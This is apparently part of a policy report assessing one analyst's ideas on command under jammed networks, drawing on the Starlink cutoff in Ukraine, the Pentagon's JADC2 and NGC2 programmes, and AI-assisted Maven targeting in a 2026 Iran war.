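The war in Ukraine offers the best evidence on how armies cope with jamming. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported that Russian jamming is so common that drone crews have to assume their links will be weak or absent at critical moments. They have adapted by combining self-navigating drones with command spread among many small units. This supports Dougherty's belief that a force can keep fighting on damaged networks. *Drone Warfare And Officer Training* describes how drones have moved authority down to lower tactical levels, and lists mental overload among the dangers of depending on technology. Dougherty worried instead that delegation itself might overload junior commanders while they are trying to survive, and he hoped AI would take over some of the work.

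In February 2026 the Russians suddenly lost access to Starlink, the satellite internet service run by the US company SpaceX. Their troops had been using it without permission and had begun fitting terminals to attack drones to get around Ukrainian jamming. SpaceX reached an agreement with Ukraine and, on 5 February, cut off terminals that were not registered there, according to OSW (2026), a Polish research institute. Russian headquarters lost track of their assault groups, and many drones could not fly. In an account that Low (2026) reposted, most of a Russian platoon drove a single unarmoured truck into a Ukrainian counterattack, and as many as 15 of them died. Ukraine retook 201 square kilometres in five days, according to a count by the news agency AFP cited in Ground News' *Starlink Shutdown Hits Russia, Fuels Ukrainian Advances* (2026).

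The effect was limited, so this is weaker support than it first appears for Dougherty's expectation that centralised armies would do badly when confused. Estonia's military intelligence chief told reporters, "We can't say the Russian chain of command has collapsed," according to Trench Art. The Institute for the Study of War, a US think tank that maps the fighting, judged the counterattacks tactical and linked them partly to disruption of the messaging app Telegram, according to the Kyiv Post's *Ukrainian Forces Press Local Counterattacks as Russian Assaults Slow After Starlink Cutoff*. OSW reported on 10 February that Russian troops were still gaining ground around Kostiantynivka and Kupiansk. Kolomychenko (2026) argued that Russia could replace both Starlink and Telegram.

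More importantly, only one side lost its links. The episode shows how much damage a sudden loss can do, as the red teams' attacks did in the games. It shows much less about which army copes better when both sides' networks are degraded, which is what degradation dominance depends on. It also exposed a weakness in the loose column of Dougherty's table, which favours small commercial satellites. These may survive jamming better than a few large ones, but their owner can switch them off. US forces have less reason than their allies to fear this from an American company.

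Ukraine is also an imperfect example of delegated command. The Kyiv Independent's *New Commander-in-Chief Drapatyi faces a manpower mess of Syrskyi's making* describes the former commander, Oleksandr Syrskyi, as a notorious micromanager in a rigid, Soviet-style system. Ukraine began moving to a permanent corps structure in 2025, but Parfonov (2025), in *Ukraine's Military Transitioning to Corps-Based Command Structure*, found that brigades with overlapping chains of command still made unified control difficult. So drone crews have shown initiative despite much interference from above. Ground attacks need more coordination. Miller cites research by the analyst Jack Watling in which drones survey and isolate a sector, then drones and artillery wear down its defenders before armoured troops move in, and a junior officer who attacked too early in this sequence would lose his men.

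Central control has not stopped Russia from learning either. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) compared Ukraine's hundreds of firms and volunteer groups with Russia's state-led system for developing weapons, and found each country ahead in some areas. In 2025 Russia began systematically collecting drone video and strike results to train AI software, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*. Its commanders may cope badly with a surprise when it happens but still adjust to it over the following months. This does not refute Dougherty's argument, which is about the opening weeks of a war, but any advantage from confusion could be brief.

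The most important comparison is with US forces, who have not fought under such jamming. Dougherty counts their initiative as an advantage, but peacetime evidence is discouraging. Lythgoe thinks Army commanders often control too much because they distrust subordinates or dislike uncertainty. His article in Joint Force Quarterly (2020) cites personality tests in which officers chosen for brigade command scored low on openness to experience, which he links to risk aversion. An essay from the US Air Force's Air University found that mission command was not yet fully part of that service's culture. In July 2026 the Mitchell Institute's *Distributed Judgment* still called the combination of shared information and decentralised decisions "under-realized in practice". It urged commanders to simplify their plans and delegate authority before the fighting starts, much as Dougherty had five years earlier.

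## JADC2 and AI in command, 2021–2026

Dougherty mostly kept current Pentagon programmes out of his report. He made an exception for JADC2 and the Air Force's part of it, the Advanced Battle Management System, because he thought they might supply the networks his proposals needed.

Dougherty saw JADC2 as a technical answer to problems that were largely psychological and organisational. Even with a better network, captains would still have to learn to act without orders. He also saw in JADC2 the old hope that buying the right system would bring back the dominance of the 1990s. The Navy's plans show why he was doubtful. The service began linking its ships' sensors and weapons long before JADC2, and it now wants a fleet that is scattered, connected and hard to find. But ships that are far apart need long-range links, which China could jam or trace.

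Dougherty proposed to judge command systems by whether US forces make better decisions, and make them sooner than the enemy, not just by whether the systems pass data. This is the right test, but it is harder to run than a test of a data link, which engineers can finish in an afternoon. Measuring decisions requires a capable opponent, many repetitions and some agreement about what the right decision was.

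Dougherty was not quite consistent about the goal. He criticised the slogan, but promised that his own mesh networks would end up "connecting every sensor to every shooter across multiple pathways". These networks would not need constant long-range connections, but the ambition is much the same. In C4ISRNET's *The Pentagon needs a plan to get punched in the mouth* (2021), an opinion piece from the same month, he called the JADC2 vision "simultaneously too ambitious, and not ambitious enough". His War on the Rocks essay that September argued more clearly that the Pentagon should expect less from the network and do more about training, organisation and command.

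### The wargame that "failed miserably"

In July 2021, between the report and the essay, Dougherty gained unexpected support from General John Hyten, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Hyten described a classified wargame from the previous October that tested a new Joint Warfighting Concept, the Pentagon's plan for how the services would fight together. One scenario was a battle over Taiwan. The concept "failed miserably", Hyten said in Defense One's *‘It Failed Miserably’* (2021). The red team had studied US methods for twenty years and knew what the blue team would do next. The blue team lost its networks almost at once.

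Hyten blamed an "information-dominance structure" that assumed US forces would have all the information they wanted, as in the Gulf War. According to Defense News (2021), he also said the concept left unresolved how forces could combine their firepower while staying scattered enough to survive. Outsiders cannot examine the game, but it addresses the objection that the CNAS games used no classified information.

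Hyten responded by issuing four directives to the services. He described the goal of the one on JADC2 as being "fully connected to a combat cloud" that held all the information anyone might need, at any time and in any place. This was an odd remedy because, although such a cloud would help a blue team that had lost its information, it depends on the connection that the red team had just broken.

General Dennis Crall, who was responsible for JADC2's technology, was more cautious. He conceded that the existing network was "too fragile to meet the demands of JADC2", according to AFCEA's *Probing the Fragility of JADC2*. He also thought it "a fool's errand" to force one data standard on every service, and preferred to translate between their formats, much as Dougherty did with his "Rosetta Stone" network. By then the two sides disagreed more about how far to rely on the network than about how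 to build it. Mark Seip, an analyst at the research organisation MITRE, told AFCEA that front-line units would sometimes have "absolutely no idea what's going on" and should be able to gather and process the information they need themselves.

In the September essay, Dougherty argued that resilience conflicts with constant high-capacity connection, so a programme that pursues both may end up incoherent or over budget. His revised goal of linking "enough" sensors to "enough" shooters is more realistic but harder to write into a contract. Two radars and one missile battery may be enough to stop one missile but far too few to stop fifty, and Dougherty offers no method for calculating how many are needed.

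### The case for a larger network

In *Battle Networks and the Future Force*, Harrison (2021), then at the think tank CSIS, made the best argument for connecting more sensors and weapons. He held that a military network's benefits grow faster than the number of sensors, weapons and links in it. He called this a "force exponent" effect, in contrast to the usual "force multiplier".

In his example, an enemy launches a hypersonic missile. An infrared satellite and nearby F-35 fighters spot the launch and direct other satellites to track the missile. Software helps operators choose which ship, aircraft or ground battery should try to shoot it down. Meanwhile, other sensors follow the launcher on the ground, commanders pick a weapon to destroy it, and AI searches old surveillance data to find where the launcher had been hidden. Each new sensor can help with several of these tasks at once.

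The benefits could grow so fast because the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of nodes. A network of *n* nodes has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 10 nodes make 45 pairs and 100 nodes make 4,950. Most pairs add little benefit, since a submarine crew, for example, seldom needs to talk to a howitzer crew, so the actual benefits must grow more slowly than the number of pairs.

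The faster a network gains value as it grows, the more an enemy gains by breaking it up. If jamming splits the 100 nodes into ten isolated groups of ten, only 450 pairs can still communicate, about 9 percent of the total, even though every radar and missile still works.

Harrison saw this danger. In his second scenario the enemy dazzles the satellites, jams the radios and hacks the ground stations. He wanted networks that split into smaller ones under attack and reconnect when they can. He also warned that "not all interoperability is worth the price". The Pentagon had tried to connect nearly everything in the 2000s, and the effort bogged down partly because it covered business systems as well as weapons. Harrison's practical advice is therefore close to Dougherty's. The main difference is that Harrison's exponential gains require most of the network to be working, and Dougherty doubts that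 it would be for long.

In *DoD’s JADC2 Strategy Should Empower Mission Command*, Hudson Institute analysts Clark and Patt argued that the Pentagon should stop designing networks to fit its chain of command. Instead, the chain of command should adapt to whichever links survive, with units grouped under the commanders who can reach them. Mission command would then be the normal method, whereas US forces now treat it as a fallback. Clark and Patt added that Chinese plans depend on US forces being predictable, and that many junior officers making their own choices are hard to predict.

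These officers would need help planning for a force whose members kept changing. Clark and Patt proposed software that adapts "playbooks" of earlier operations, real or simulated, to the situation. This could undo some of the benefit, because if every officer's software draws on the same playbooks, their plans may start to look alike, and an enemy who stole a copy would learn a good deal about what to expect.

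### Software in place of a staff

The main drawback of Dougherty's proposal is that loose operations put an extra load on junior commanders in the middle of a fight, and his case for AI starts from this problem. Staff officers can concentrate on planning largely because they work somewhere safer. Dougherty rules out giving each junior commander a miniature staff, so he concludes that much of the staff's work will "have to happen automatically".

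Dougherty asks for experiments to test whether AI and more autonomous weapons can support loose operations, help units communicate directly and make it easier to switch between loose and tight control. The experiments would also test whether a junior commander can use drones and other services' weapons without being distracted from the fight. He recommends "bounded autonomy" but does not define the bounds.

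Dougherty wants AI most for units whose networks have failed, but as Harrison pointed out, military AI needs large amounts of timely sensor data and a robust network to carry it. Running software on a unit's own computers, with data from its own drones, would avoid part of this problem, but the software would have little information that the unit didn't already have.

Dougherty also does not say how a commander should check the software's advice or when to distrust it. The officers he has in mind are too busy to do the staff work, so they are probably too busy to check the advice thoroughly. Someone would have to decide beforehand what the software may do without approval. For example, it might choose a drone's route but need a person to confirm any target near houses.

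This gap matters more because Dougherty wants US forces to deceive the enemy's algorithms. Chinese and Russian planners rely on detailed calculations of the balance of forces, and both countries are automating more of this work. False data could lead them to misjudge their chances or stop trusting their own systems. In the CNAS games, blue teams expected break-ins at Transportation Command and the air operations centres, so they planted false data for the intruders to steal. This kind of deception is attractive because it doesn't require striking Chinese or Russian territory. But the enemy can also use it, and decoys that fool a US company's software could mislead its commander.

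A deceived machine's behavior is also hard to predict. Harrison compared military algorithms with those that trade shares. In May 2010 trading programs reacted to one another and to human traders, and the Dow Jones share index fell by more than 9 percent in under five minutes. It recovered most of the loss within 15 minutes, but a missile strike cannot be undone. Harrison warned that an opponent who cannot see what is happening may mistake a defensive move for an attack, or miss a sign that the other side wants to stop. Dougherty hopes that Chinese and Russian leaders would be more cautious if they doubted their own systems. That is plausible before a war, but less so once they think they are under attack.

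### From the slogan to CJADC2

The Pentagon renamed JADC2 in 2023, adding a "C" for "Combined" to bring in allies. Demarest (2024) reported in *Pentagon achieves ‘minimum viable’ version of CJADC2, Hicks says* that Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defence secretary, had announced in February 2024 that a "minimum viable capability" was "real and ready now". She called it extremely reliable but would not say where it was or what it was for, so outsiders could not tell whether it would survive jamming. The capability grew out of the Global Information Dominance Experiments, a series of tests held about every three months, whose name still used the old word "dominance".

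In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the Air Force had made some progress in documenting its plans for the Advanced Battle Management System but still had more to do. GAO reviewed the whole CJADC2 effort in *Defense Command and Control* (2025), and reported that a senior Air Force official said people now largely regarded "every sensor to every shooter" as unrealistic and unhelpful. The Pentagon had also listed 12 functions that CJADC2 systems should perform, including helping commanders send the mission-type orders used in mission command. Both changes bring official thinking closer to Dougherty's, though nothing shows that he caused them.

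The management of CJADC2 was weaker. The Pentagon had requested more than $1.4 billion for it in the 2025 financial year but had no framework for directing the money or measuring progress. Officials at several regional and functional commands could not explain how their own projects contributed. Excessive secrecy kept units from sharing data, and CJADC2's leaders told the auditors that solving such problems was beyond their remit. In February 2026 The Washington Times (2026) reported that the GAO had also found that a system for coordinating attacks across the services had languished after its prototype stage in the Pacific.

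Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, said that tools from one experiment let it identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours. This figure is the command's own estimate and does not measure mistakes. If the same number of people worked the same hours, each target would get a tenth of the attention, and if the error rate stayed the same, there would be ten times as many errors. A second result is closer to Dougherty's test of better decisions. The Pentagon joined two data systems, which let planners see at once whether supplies could support a proposed operation and change the plan if they could not.

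### The Army's new network

CJADC2 was still the official label in April 2026, when The Watch's *Joint force, allies make progress on command and control modernization* (2026) called it a cornerstone of US and allied plans. By then the Army was testing its own system, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), with whole divisions. NGC2 has four layers: radios and satellite links, computers and storage, shared data, and the applications that soldiers use. The Army hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032. It had identified about $3.3 billion in costs through 2026, but GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) found neither a detailed fielding schedule nor an estimate of the lifetime cost.

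Security concerns about the prototype emerged before it had faced serious jamming. In October 2025 an internal Army memo came to light that described "fundamental security" problems in the system, much of which the defence technology companies Anduril and Palantir are building (Reuters, *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk,' US Army memo*, 2025). The memo's author wanted the Army to treat the system as "very high risk" because an enemy might gain lasting, undetectable access (BNN Bloomberg, 2025). Anduril replied that the memo was out of date, and Palantir said that nobody had found flaws in its platform. The Army's chief information officer said the service and the developer had dealt with the vulnerabilities (Collins, *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*, 2025).

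The repairs may well have worked, but Dougherty had this danger in mind when he advised the Pentagon to assume that intruders were already inside its networks. On that view, the Army should also test how a division fights while an undetected enemy reads its data. In June 2026, the Army chose Anduril to lead a common data layer for NGC2, according to DefenseScoop (2026). A common layer makes sharing easier, but a flaw in it could affect every division that uses it.

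Tests under electronic attack came later and grew harder. After an exercise in early 2026, Army evaluators judged the radio and satellite links resilient but noted that the exercise had not stressed them fully. In April and May, engineers used an emulator to imitate electronic attacks on the 4th Infantry Division's networks, according to the U.S. Army's *Emulating the invisible threat*. The division also fought through cyber and electromagnetic attacks based on real threats, according to the military's media service DVIDS (2026). Borgeson's *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits* (2026) reports that the Army used a simulated threat environment again in July, at a large exercise in the Californian desert. Dougherty wanted this kind of training, but an emulator imposes only the faults its engineers have thought of, and a real enemy looks for others.

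About 10,000 soldiers took part in the July exercise, and a reporter spent four days with them for DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026). Soldiers liked the live tracking of units and some of the AI applications, but they lost their connections fairly often and some equipment overheated. A few soldiers kept an antenna working by cooling it with a T-shirt soaked in iced water. The division's commander called NGC2 "ready, but not done", and the Army announced that it was ready to spread the system across the force, according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026).

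In Axios' *Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert* (2026), General Christopher LaNeve insisted to reporters that NGC2 did not replace what a commander has always done, but let him do it on the move and with his forces spread out. That is consistent with Dougherty's argument. Finding out whether commanders made better decisions with NGC2 would require a comparison with units using the old system, not just a check that the antennas stayed cool.

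### Maven in the Iran war

In the 2026 war with Iran, US forces used Maven, Palantir's AI-assisted targeting system, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). That is about one every 86 seconds, although many people worked at once and may have prepared some targets well in advance.

One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. US officials cited in press reports blamed old intelligence, warnings that nobody acted on and overreliance on AI. Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings as of late November.

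More than one of these explanations can be true. Software can work as designed and still recommend a bad target if its data is old. The person approving the strike then has to notice how old the data is, which is harder when hundreds of other targets are waiting. Dougherty left open how people would check the machines' work when he proposed giving them the staff's tasks. Here the problem arose among officers at headquarters, who could check far more easily than a captain under fire.

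The war was a weaker test of networks. Iran's attacks in the Gulf did not stop US commanders from running the air war from South Carolina, and the pace of the strikes suggests that their links across the Atlantic held and that Maven had plenty of data. China could do much more to cut off both the links and the data. Old intelligence may have caused the deaths at Minab, and jamming would make such mistakes more likely because a unit that loses its links has to choose targets using increasingly outdated information.
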